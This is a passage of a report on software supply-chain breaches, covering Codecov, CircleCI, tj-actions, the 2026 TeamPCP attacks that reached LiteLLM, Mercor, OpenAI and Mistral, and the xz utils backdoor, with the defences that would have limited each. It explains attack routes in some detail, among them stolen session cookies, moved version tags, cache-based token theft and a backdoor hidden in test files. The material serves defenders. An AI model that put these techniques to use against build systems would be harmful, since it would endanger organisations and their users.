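The attacker got in through a key that Codecov had published by accident. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the key was in a public container image for customers running Codecov's software themselves. Each step in building an image adds a layer, and a file deleted in a later step remains in the earlier layer, where anyone who downloads the image can find it. The key let its holder change the files in the Google Cloud storage from which Codecov distributed the script.

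The attacker changed one line of the script so that it sent the build machine's environment variables and the address of the customer's repository to an outside server. The rest of the script stayed the same, so customers' builds had no obvious reason to fail. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April when the malicious version was online.

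Nobody noticed the breach for 60 days. On 1 April, a customer found that the hash of the downloaded script did not match the one Codecov published on GitHub. The check worked because the attacker controlled only the storage that held the script, and the hash was published elsewhere. Codecov had always offered this check but admitted that it had not documented it properly, so probably few customers used it.

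Codecov removed the malicious line at once but did not tell customers until two weeks later, on 15 April. Until then, customers had no reason to replace keys that the attacker already held. Codecov said it needed the time to investigate and give customers accurate information, and that it was coordinating with law enforcement. From 29 April, it showed affected customers the names of the variables that might have leaked.

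On 22 April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), urging customers to replace their credentials. It issued a second alert, *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), on 30 April. Both came after Codecov's own notices and passed on the company's guidance, so customers who waited for the government's warning lost another week.

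Codecov has not published how many customers were exposed. Security Affairs' *Codecov was a victim of a supply chain attack* lists Atlassian, Procter & Gamble, GoDaddy and the Washington Post among Codecov's users, but does not report that the attacker took anything from them. Customers who ran their own copy of Codecov were probably safe, because their builds normally fetched the script from that copy.

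A few customers disclosed harm. The security company Rapid7 said the attackers had accessed some of its source code, according to Security Magazine. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud infrastructure, announced that the breach had exposed the private key it used to sign its releases. It replaced the key and reported no sign of misuse. If the attackers had used the key, one altered line at Codecov might have led to a second supply-chain compromise at HashiCorp, which has many customers of its own.

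### CircleCI, December 2022 to January 2023

CircleCI runs customers' builds on its own machines and stores the secrets those builds need. According to its incident report (CircleCI, 2023), the breach began when malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022. The company's antivirus software did not detect the malware.

The engineer had logged in with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a login, the browser stores a session cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. The malware stole that cookie, which let the attacker act as the engineer from another computer without passing either check. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems, so the attacker could create them too.

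The attacker explored the systems on 19 December and copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the attacker also took the encryption keys from the memory of a running program. CircleCI found no evidence of attacker activity in its systems after that day.

A customer alerted CircleCI on 29 December after noticing suspicious use of a token that gave CircleCI access to the customer's GitHub account. By then the malware had been on the laptop for 13 days, and the theft had happened a week earlier. CircleCI confirmed the next day that someone had stolen the token. It had worked out the scope of the breach by 4 January 2023, when it cut off the engineer's account and emailed customers to tell them to replace every secret they had stored. *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (Gergely, 2023) describes engineers returning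 from the winter break to that email.

Replacing credentials for so many customers at once was slow. CircleCI took a week, from 31 December to 7 January, to replace all of its customers' GitHub tokens, even though GitHub had raised the limit on how many requests it could send. CircleCI also had to work with Atlassian to replace tokens for Bitbucket, another code-hosting service, and with AWS to notify customers whose cloud keys might have leaked.

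CircleCI did not publish a number of exposed customers either. It told everyone who had stored secrets with it during the period to assume the attacker had them. Fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access to their other systems by the time of the incident report. The true number may be higher, because CircleCI could not tell whether someone had used a stolen key at another company, and a customer without good logs might not know.

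In its report, CircleCI did not blame the engineer and called the breach a failure of the company's systems. That seems right, since any large company should expect malware to infect a laptop occasionally. The more serious design problem was that an attacker could reach the secrets of a great many companies through one employee's browser session.

### tj-actions, March 2025

The GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change would alter, so that a build can skip tests it doesn't need. Over 23,000 repositories used it. The attacker reached the action by stealing one project's credentials and using them to get into the next, and so could compromise those repositories without breaking into GitHub.

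Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, reconstructed the sequence for the security company Palo Alto Networks:

1. In November 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in Java code, stored a personal access token in one of the project's automated workflows. That workflow gave code from outside contributors access to its secrets.
2. On 6 December, the attacker submitted a malicious contribution and stole the token.
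3. On 11 March 2025, the attacker used the token to add a new account to the main SpotBugs project. That account stole a second token, which belonged to someone who also maintained reviewdog, a set of tools for reviewing code.
4. The same day, the attacker moved a version tag in one of reviewdog's actions to malicious code for just under two hours. The build process for tj-actions/changed-files ran the malicious code and leaked a token that could change the project.
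5. On 14 March, the attacker used that token against Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, and then against everyone else who used the action.

The attack on Coinbase came first and was hard to detect. The attacker made a version of the action specifically for agentkit, a Coinbase project for AI agents that had started using the action only a week earlier. Coinbase's build ran it at 15:10 UTC and leaked a token with write access to the repository. After an outside researcher warned Coinbase, a maintainer removed the affected workflow at 16:37. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset.

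Twenty minutes later, the attacker moved all of the action's version tags to malicious code. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 of them. Any build that then referred to the action by a tag ran code that searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read on a public repository. The attacker had disguised the malicious change as the work of the update tool Renovate, and Gil and colleagues found that the project merged it automatically.

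The security company StepSecurity detected the attack the same day, when its monitoring software flagged builds contacting an unexpected internet address. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that GitHub removed the action at 14:00 UTC on 15 March, about 21 hours after the tags moved. The earlier stages had lasted far longer, and nobody publicly connected the December theft to an attack until after March, partly because GitHub does not record tag changes in the audit logs of projects on its free plan.

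CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) advised organisations to check every build that used the action between 12 March and 12:00 UTC on 15 March, and to replace any exposed secrets immediately. If Sharma's removal time is right, that period ends two hours too early.

Gil and colleagues could not explain why the attacker, after working quietly for months, printed secrets where anyone could see them. They also did not know whether the attacker had specifically targeted any organisation besides Coinbase.

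### From 23,000 repositories to 218

The security company Endor Labs found that 218 repositories had leaked secrets in their public logs, about 1% of those that used the action. GitGuardian, another security company, made its own count. Both companies sell products for preventing such leaks, but their results suggest that the leak was smaller than early headlines implied.

| What they counted | Endor Labs, as reported by Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* | GitGuardian |
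|---|---|---|
| Repositories found to refer to the action | 5,416 | About 14,000, over six months |
| Use during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflow runs |
| Signs of a leak or exploitation | 218 repositories | 276 workflow runs |

The starting figures differ because the companies searched in different ways, and neither matches the 23,000 that Sharma reports. The largest drop in Endor Labs' count came from timing, as 89% of the repositories did not run the action during the attack. An action runs only when something triggers the build, such as a change to the code. The tags moved on a Friday, and GitHub removed the action on Saturday, when many projects were probably quiet.

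Of the 614 repositories that ran the action, roughly a third leaked secrets. Some of the others had pinned it to a commit hash, so moving the tags did not affect them, and some had run it before the tags moved. GitGuardian found that about 30% of the changes it examined used a pinned version. It also found 15 runs in which the malicious code worked but had no secrets to print.

Fast detection therefore protected more repositories than pinning did. Codecov's altered script was online on and off for 60 days. If the malicious version of the action had stayed online that long, most active projects that referred to the action by a tag would eventually have run it.

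The counts also miss some leaks. When GitGuardian looked, the owners of 237 repositories had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, nearly a quarter of the runs it had identified. Neither company could read the logs of private repositories, where the malicious code also ran. Only people with access to those repositories could see what it printed, and Sharma found no evidence that it had sent secrets to a remote server.

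Most of the leaked secrets were of little use to an attacker. GitGuardian found 603 secrets, of which 466 (77%) were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for a single job. These expire when the job ends or after 24 hours. In SC Magazine UK's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs says an attacker would have to use such a token while the job was still running. The other 137 secrets included AWS keys, longer-lasting GitHub tokens and passwords for Docker Hub, a registry of container images. Endor Labs estimated that fewer of these other credentials had leaked, a "few dozen", according to The Hacker News (2025).

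Only 1% of the leaked secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Most would have expired on their own, though many owners also acted quickly, which is how GitGuardian explains the low figure.

A small number of leaks would not reassure a lab that was the target. The malicious reviewdog tag was online for less than two hours, but the attacker needed only one dependent project, tj-actions, to run it in that time. Gil and colleagues' map of projects that depended on reviewdog's action, directly or through other actions, had almost 160,000 public repositories in its outermost ring.

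### What would have protected the victims

Three common precautions would each have limited the damage in at least two of the breaches.

| Precaution | Codecov | CircleCI | tj-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Less time to use stolen keys | Fewer useful keys to steal from storage | Probably breaks the chain of stolen tokens |
| Pinning to a hash | Helps if it covers the downloaded script | No help | Helps if it covers every action involved |
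| Keeping release keys out of test jobs | Altered script finds no release keys | No help if CircleCI stores both sets of keys | Malicious action finds less to steal |

**Short-lived credentials** replace a stored key with one that a job requests when it needs it. CircleCI recommends OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard way for one service to prove an identity to another. With a cloud provider, it works as follows:

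1. When the job starts, the build service gives it a signed statement of which customer and project it belongs to.
2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and the customer's own rules, which might allow only one project to upload files to a particular folder.
4. If everything matches, the provider issues a credential that expires soon afterwards, often within an hour.

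The customer then leaves no permanent cloud key with the build service. In the Codecov breach, a permanent key stolen on 31 January would have worked for 74 days before its owner received any warning. A one-hour credential would have been useful only to an attacker who acted within the hour. Because the altered script sent credentials out immediately, a well-prepared attacker could have automated their use in that time, but would have had to do so separately for each victim.

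The tj-actions attacker waited 95 days between stealing the SpotBugs maintainer's token and using it to enter the main project. That plan would have failed if the token had expired after 30 days, though the attacker might have moved faster if the expiry date had been obvious. The token also worked across several repositories, and limiting it to the one that needed it would have stopped the attacker at the same point.

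Short-lived cloud credentials would have helped at CircleCI, since the attacker copied stored data and could not have used credentials that had already expired. But CircleCI also held tokens for reading customers' code on GitHub, including those of customers who used OIDC for cloud access. An intruder who obtained a build service's key for signing identity statements could also forge a statement for any customer, much as Storm-0558 forged Microsoft logins. CircleCI did not report losing such a key.

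Pinning to a hash would have protected a customer's build from the moved tags at tj-actions, provided that the customer had pinned every action involved. The tj-actions project's own build ran a second action, which in turn ran reviewdog's, so pinning only the outer action would still have let in the malicious code. Attackers moved version tags again in March 2026, this time 75 of the 76 tags of an action for the security scanner Trivy, according to Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise*.

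The attacker altered only the stored copy of Codecov's script, but the breach also affected customers who used Codecov's GitHub action, which evidently fetched the script when it ran. Pinning the action would not have protected them, because it would not have pinned the script. Customers were protected if they compared the script with its published hash before each run or used a clean local copy.

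Pinning would not have helped at CircleCI. The attacker took the keys from CircleCI's database without altering any code that customers ran, so every package and action could still have matched its approved hash.

**Keeping release keys out of test jobs** limits what a malicious tool can find. A job that measures test coverage doesn't need the key that signs a company's releases. If testing and signing run on separate machines with separate secrets, an altered coverage script can take only the test job's secrets. Permissions can be limited too. Coinbase's affected workflow had permission to change anything in its repository, but a job that only lists changed files needs only permission to read them.

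This separation would not have helped at CircleCI if the customer stored both sets of keys there. CircleCI lets customers restrict which projects can use a secret, and advises them to do so, but that restriction applies to customers' jobs and does not stop someone reading the database directly. The release key would have been safe only if the customer kept it elsewhere, such as in its own hardware.

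CircleCI also suggests limiting which internet addresses can use a key. The attacker connected through commercial data centres and VPN services, so a system that accepted connections only from CircleCI's own machines would have refused the stolen key from those addresses. This defence works only if the attacker cannot start jobs inside CircleCI.

A frontier lab that ran its own build service instead of sharing one would have fewer outside companies to trust, but it would have to isolate jobs and protect their secrets itself. Stawinski and Khan broke into test machines that PyTorch's maintainers ran themselves.

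## AI companies hit through shared developer tools in 2026

The thefts at Codecov, CircleCI and tj-actions showed how attackers can use stolen build secrets to break into one company after another. In 2026, similar attacks reached OpenAI, the French lab Mistral AI, and Mercor, which supplies training data to several frontier labs. Mercor's breach began with the security scanner Trivy. OpenAI's two incidents began with malicious versions of the JavaScript packages Axios and TanStack.

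Police and security companies blame most of these attacks on TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, cited in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group hides malware in a tool that developers use, steals the developers' credentials, and uses them to alter the tools those developers publish. This method resembles the tj-actions attack.

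Attacking companies through shared developer tools does not take exceptional skill. In Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes TeamPCP as "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use techniques others had published.

### How the theft at Trivy led to LiteLLM

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws, and many companies run it automatically in their builds. Aqua disclosed a first breach on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials, but this took several days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that, according to Aqua, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials during those days.

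On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and moved nearly all the version tags of its GitHub action to altered code. Trivy's release system then built the malicious version and sent it to Docker Hub and other official download points, so customers who used only official sources could still receive it. The altered action searched the memory of each build machine for secrets.

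Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attacks that followed.

| Date in March 2026 | What the attackers altered |
|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy and its GitHub actions |
| 20–22 | More than 40 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript |
| 23 | Two GitHub actions and two code-editor extensions linked to the security company Checkmarx |
| 24 | Two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI |
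| 27 | Two versions of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services |

The npm attacks used a worm, a program that spreads itself. It stole publishing tokens from infected machines, found which packages each token could change, and published malicious versions of those packages.

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. It needs a key for each company's service, so a machine that runs LiteLLM may hold several valuable keys.

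In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identified three weaknesses in their build process. They had not pinned the scanner Trivy to a particular version, every build step shared one CircleCI environment, and that environment held long-lasting keys, including the one for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. Trivy could therefore read the publishing key. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts over 230 secrets that the scanning job could reach.

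The evidence for this route is incomplete. Boost Security checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March and found that every build in the sample had installed a clean version of Trivy. LiteLLM did not use the altered GitHub action either. Boost kept Trivy as its working hypothesis but thought the malicious copy might have arrived through a developer's computer or another build job. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the connection to Trivy as a belief, whereas a Python security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) states it as fact. If the theft happened on a developer's computer, pinning Trivy in the build would not have prevented it.

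Stronger evidence links the attacks on both projects to the same group. The attackers buried public warnings about Trivy and LiteLLM under spam comments, and 89 of the 95 spam accounts in Boost's Trivy sample reappeared in the LiteLLM spam. They also wrote "teampcp owns BerriAI" on 15 repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM.

The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and its malicious code ran only if a program used LiteLLM's proxy server. A second version followed soon afterwards, with code that ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Both collected passwords and keys and installed a backdoor. If the malware found a suitable Kubernetes credential, it could also start privileged containers across the cluster. A researcher who installed LiteLLM for a small experiment could therefore have exposed every machine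 in a poorly isolated cluster.

PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to warn about the malware, after it caused serious problems on his computer. Malware that ran without obvious problems might have stayed online much longer. The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive and used it to close another researcher's public warning about an hour after he posted it.

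Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were those who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which pinned its dependencies.

### What Mercor and its customers said

Mercor, which recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, confirmed a security breach to Fortune (2026). Fortune names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor describes itself as one of thousands of firms that the LiteLLM compromise affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

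Mercor confirmed less than others later claimed. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects were unconfirmed, according to Fortune. A group using the name Lapsus$, also the name of the extortion group that broke into NVIDIA in 2022, claimed to be selling about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, according to Particle.news' summary of press reports, *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*.

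Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. OpenAI continued its Mercor projects but was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to Particle.news. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also opened an investigation. Fortune's list of Mercor customers does not include Google or xAI, but the list is incomplete, so either company may still have used Mercor.

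Even a lab that kept LiteLLM off its own machines could have lost the information it had given Mercor. That information may be sensitive, because the questions a lab pays experts to answer can reveal what it wants its next model to do better. One breach at Mercor therefore put the research secrets of three competitors at risk. But supplying training data does not require access to a lab's model weights, and none of these reports suggests that Mercor had such access.

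### How many organisations lost data

In August 2026, two security companies published estimates based on files the attackers had collected. CloudSEK used about 434,000 files to identify more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives 2,500 in its text, not the 2,100 in its headline, possibly because CloudSEK revised its count. None of these figures is a count of confirmed victims. SecurityWeek reports that CloudSEK warned that its figures do not prove the attackers compromised every organisation listed or stole every credential.

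The other company, Hudson Rock, examined 433,909 files, apparently much the same collection. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports Hudson Rock's results.

| Who counted | Organisations | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | Potential exposure |
| Hudson Rock | 2,488 company domains | 118,829 records from build machines |
| Australian Federal Police | More than 1,000 | Estimated victims of the TeamPCP campaign |

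CloudSEK also refers to 434,000 exposed build pipelines, but that number almost exactly matches the number of files. Hudson Rock could link only about 27% of the files to a company, and even those links can be misleading. In one case, an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the data came from its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contained working secrets with no sign of who owned them, so the true number of affected organisations could be higher or lower than 2,500.

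Most of this exposure probably did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. If this is right, only about 125 of the 2,500 organisations first lost data through LiteLLM. Most of the others probably first lost it through Trivy, which the attackers had altered five days before LiteLLM. SOCRadar, CloudSEK and Hudson Rock all sell threat intelligence, and their analyses depend on stolen files that outsiders cannot easily examine.

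CloudSEK's list includes NVIDIA and AWS, two of the suppliers that frontier labs rely on most. Being on the list does not mean that attackers reached NVIDIA's driver builds or AWS's control plane. In Cyber Daily, CloudSEK says that "large AI companies and model providers" were among those exposed, but that could include many companies besides frontier labs.

Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and charged them over the TeamPCP attacks. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in the group (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Police believe the group stole over 500,000 credentials, and they have not ruled out further arrests.

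### LiteLLM's second compromise, in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process by separating build steps, moving towards short-lived credentials and starting to sign its container images. An attacker still published another malicious version in October 2026.

In May, LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October, an unidentified attacker used the key to get into the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

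Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious code and to approve it. In March, the attackers had bypassed the release process and uploaded files directly to PyPI. Better release controls are a good defence against such uploads, but they protect less against someone who can act as the project's own staff.

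Version 1.107.0 stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims could be much smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and some downloads never run. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz thought this fitted a known crime in which thieves run AI services on somebody else's account. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October release when Martin's article appeared on 26 October.

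### OpenAI's signing workflow and Axios

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests over the internet. Developers download it over 100 million times a week. In late March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers and published two malicious versions. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) describes the group as known mainly for cryptocurrency theft. The malicious versions were online for only a few hours, but the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

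On 31 March, one of the malicious versions ran inside an automated GitHub workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT and Codex, a coding tool. The workflow had access to OpenAI's signing certificate, which macOS uses to check that an app comes from OpenAI, and to the material OpenAI uses to have its apps notarised, or approved by Apple. Someone who stole the certificate could have tried to pass off malware as Codex and start another supply-chain compromise on the computers of developers who trusted it.

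OpenAI disclosed the incident on 10 April. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available to the job. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, arranged with Apple to block new approvals under the old one, and required Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It also checked earlier approvals and found no unexpected ones.

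OpenAI traced the problem to two mistakes in the workflow. The workflow referred to a GitHub action by a floating tag instead of a specific commit hash, and it had no release-age delay, a rule that rejects software versions until a set time after their publication. Even a one-day delay would probably have prevented the problem, provided it covered Axios. OpenAI's account also shows that a job with access to a signing certificate was downloading and running new code from the internet, a third weakness that the company did not list as a cause.

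### TanStack and OpenAI's source code

In May, attackers compromised TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries, and used it to spread the Mini Shai-Hulud malware. Help Net Security lists TanStack among TeamPCP's alleged attacks, so OpenAI's two incidents appear to have come from unrelated attackers.

The attackers used a cache to take TanStack's publishing token from the project's build system "at the exact moment it was created", according to TanStack's statement in The Hacker News (2026). They did not steal a developer's password or an old token. Build services use caches to keep files from one job for later jobs. If a less trusted job can write to a cache that the release job uses, its files can run with the release job's permissions. Short-lived credentials might have limited the theft at LiteLLM in March, but they did not protect TanStack, because the attackers had automated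 the token theft.

The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and used their access to enter some of the company's internal code repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, OpenAI confirmed that the malware stole "limited credential material" from those repositories and said that no other information or code was taken. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI replaced all the certificates, so Mac users had to update their apps for the second time in about two months. The company also replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

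After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun to introduce release-age delays and software that checked where packages came from. It was rolling these controls out in stages, and six weeks after the incident the two devices had not yet received them. OpenAI said the new settings would have blocked the malicious package. A large company may need six weeks to test new settings without disrupting its developers' work, but during that time attackers need to find only one device without them.

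OpenAI said it found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, altered its software, or compromised its production systems or intellectual property. It also found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials. Code repositories can also hold research secrets, but if OpenAI's account is right, the malware took only credentials from the repositories it reached.

### What Mistral confirmed

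The TanStack compromise also led to malicious versions of Mistral's packages, which developers use to connect their programs to its models. Mistral confirmed this in an advisory and said the attack had affected one developer's device. It found no evidence that its infrastructure had been breached.

TeamPCP claimed to have taken more. It offered to sell about 5 gigabytes of what it described as Mistral's internal source code for $25,000, and threatened to publish the files if nobody bought them within a week. According to The Hacker News, Mistral's advisory did not confirm any theft of source code. Both accounts could be accurate, because an attacker could copy 5 gigabytes of code from a single developer's laptop without gaining access to the company's servers. TeamPCP also had a reason to exaggerate, since it was trying to sell the files.

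Mistral was a victim of the malware and also distributed it, so anyone who installed the altered packages could have their credentials stolen too. The security company Hunt.io found that the Linux malware could send data out in three ways, one of which used the victim's own GitHub repository. Blocking the attackers' server would not have been enough on a machine that could still reach GitHub, as developers' machines usually need to.

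### Model weights and the limits of self-reporting

There is no public evidence that anyone stole model weights in any of these incidents. The malware mainly collected credentials, and the systems known to be affected at OpenAI and Mistral were developers' devices, code repositories and a build workflow, not training clusters. However, attackers can use stolen credentials to reach other systems.

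Most of what is known about the damage comes from the affected companies. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm after both incidents, and LiteLLM hired Google's Mandiant, but OpenAI's public conclusions are its own. The reliability of a company's statement that it found "no evidence" of theft also depends on how much its logs recorded and how far back they went. OpenAI's reports are more useful than a bare denial because they give specific causes, including its own mistakes. A lab that has published nothing about these packages may have avoided them, or may have found a problem and not disclosed it.

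Outsiders can occasionally check such claims. In August 2026, nearly five months after the LiteLLM attack, independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some still worked, though the organisation that owned them insisted it had replaced them.

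## The xz utils backdoor

The attackers who altered Axios and LiteLLM used stolen accounts and keys, and their malicious versions stayed online for only hours. The attack on xz Utils, a free compression tool found in nearly every version of Linux, took much longer. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, gained the right to publish its releases, and then added a backdoor (a hidden way into machines that installed the software) to two releases. Because frontier labs' servers generally run Linux, a component like xz could give an attacker greater reach than NVIDIA's driver or PyTorch.

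### How the login service came to load xz

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008, with help from others. It compresses files to about 70% of their size under the older gzip format, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024). Linux developers adopted it for software archives and kernel images. Other programs can use the same compression by loading liblzma, a library that comes with xz Utils.

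Administrators usually log in to a Linux server remotely through SSH. A program called sshd on the server waits for connections and checks each user's key or password. It runs with administrator rights because it has to open sessions for any user.

The standard version of sshd doesn't use liblzma. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that Debian and several other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises a machine's services. To do this, the modified sshd loaded a library called libsystemd, which in turn loaded liblzma.

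The distributions needed only a simple notification, but a library runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it. Whoever controlled liblzma could therefore run code inside sshd, the program that decides who may log in. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified sshd in this way, so their sshd never loaded liblzma.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change to the xz mailing list on 29 October 2021. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in the early contributions to xz. A change that Jia Tan made to another project, libarchive, in November 2021 looks more suspicious. It replaced a function with a less secure one, according to an Ars Technica account quoted in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Nobody has established whether that change was part of the same plan.

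In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's changes, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Someone called Dennis Ens joined in the following month. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". The complaints continued. Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of the work, and Kumar asked why Jia Tan couldn't add changes directly. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

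Cox thinks the people complaining were probably invented. The journalist Brian Krebs had noticed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. If one group controlled all these identities, it was both pressuring Collin and offering him the solution. But real users write similar emails to overworked developers, so Collin had little reason to suspect a plot.

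Jia Tan then gained control of the project gradually.

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's organisation on GitHub |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the bug reports, which had gone only to Collin |
| By 30 December 2022 | Permission to change the code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | The release process, starting with version 5.4.2 |
| 20 March 2023 | Reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service |
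| 19 January 2024 | The project's website |

The Intercept (2024) reported that Jia Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. Some preparation for the attack looked like ordinary maintenance. In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a change that let liblzma choose its fastest checksum function at start-up. The backdoor later used this mechanism to get into sshd. In July, Jia Tan switched the mechanism off in OSS-Fuzz's tests, saying it was incompatible with one of the testing tools.

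### The backdoored releases

Jia Tan hid the backdoor in two places. One was the public repository, where Jia Tan added the malicious code on 23 February 2024, disguised inside test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test against, and the project's notes had long explained that many of these had no readable source, so a reviewer would not have expected to understand them.

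The test files were harmless without a script to extract the code. Jia Tan put that script only in the release archive for version 5.6.0, published the next day. Release archives often include build scripts that the repository lacks, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself. Distributions commonly built xz from the archive, and anyone who read only the public repository would have missed the script.

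The script added the backdoor only to packages built for Debian-style or Red Hat-style distributions on 64-bit x86 processors. Freund suspected that limiting it to package builds was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once sshd loaded the altered library, the backdoor took over part of the check on a user's login key. Akamai's *XZ Utilsバックドア* (2024), citing analysis by Filippo Valsorda, explains that the backdoor looked for a command in the data sent at login, confirmed that it came from the attacker, and ran it before the login finished. Only the holder of a particular private key could send a command that passed this check, so other criminals could not use the backdoor and defenders could not find affected machines by sending test commands over the network.

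Checking signatures would not have protected anyone, because the signatures on both malicious archives were genuine. Jia Tan was by then one of the project's legitimate publishers, and Collin confirms in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), published under his username, that Jia Tan created and signed the archives.

Version 5.6.0 caused errors in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults. Reports of the errors came from Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan published a misleading fix on 8 March, then replaced the malicious test files and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. A systemd contributor had proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies, and the project accepted the proposal on 5 March. The change would apparently have defeated the attack in newer versions of systemd, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that it made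 the attacker hurry.

Jia Tan also pressed distributions to adopt the new versions, and began writing to a Fedora developer on 27 February. On 25 March, Hans Jansen returned and asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, and Debian did so two days later. Jia Tan made the same request to Ubuntu on 28 March.

### How close it came to production servers

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running small performance tests on a development version of Debian when he noticed that sshd was using too much processing power. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. The backdoor caused the delay by searching the program's memory for the function it was designed to replace.

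Freund had also seen Valgrind errors and traced both problems to liblzma. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the official xz releases were malicious. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

| Distribution | Where the malicious versions appeared | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
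| Debian | Testing, unstable and experimental versions | Stable releases, as far as is known |
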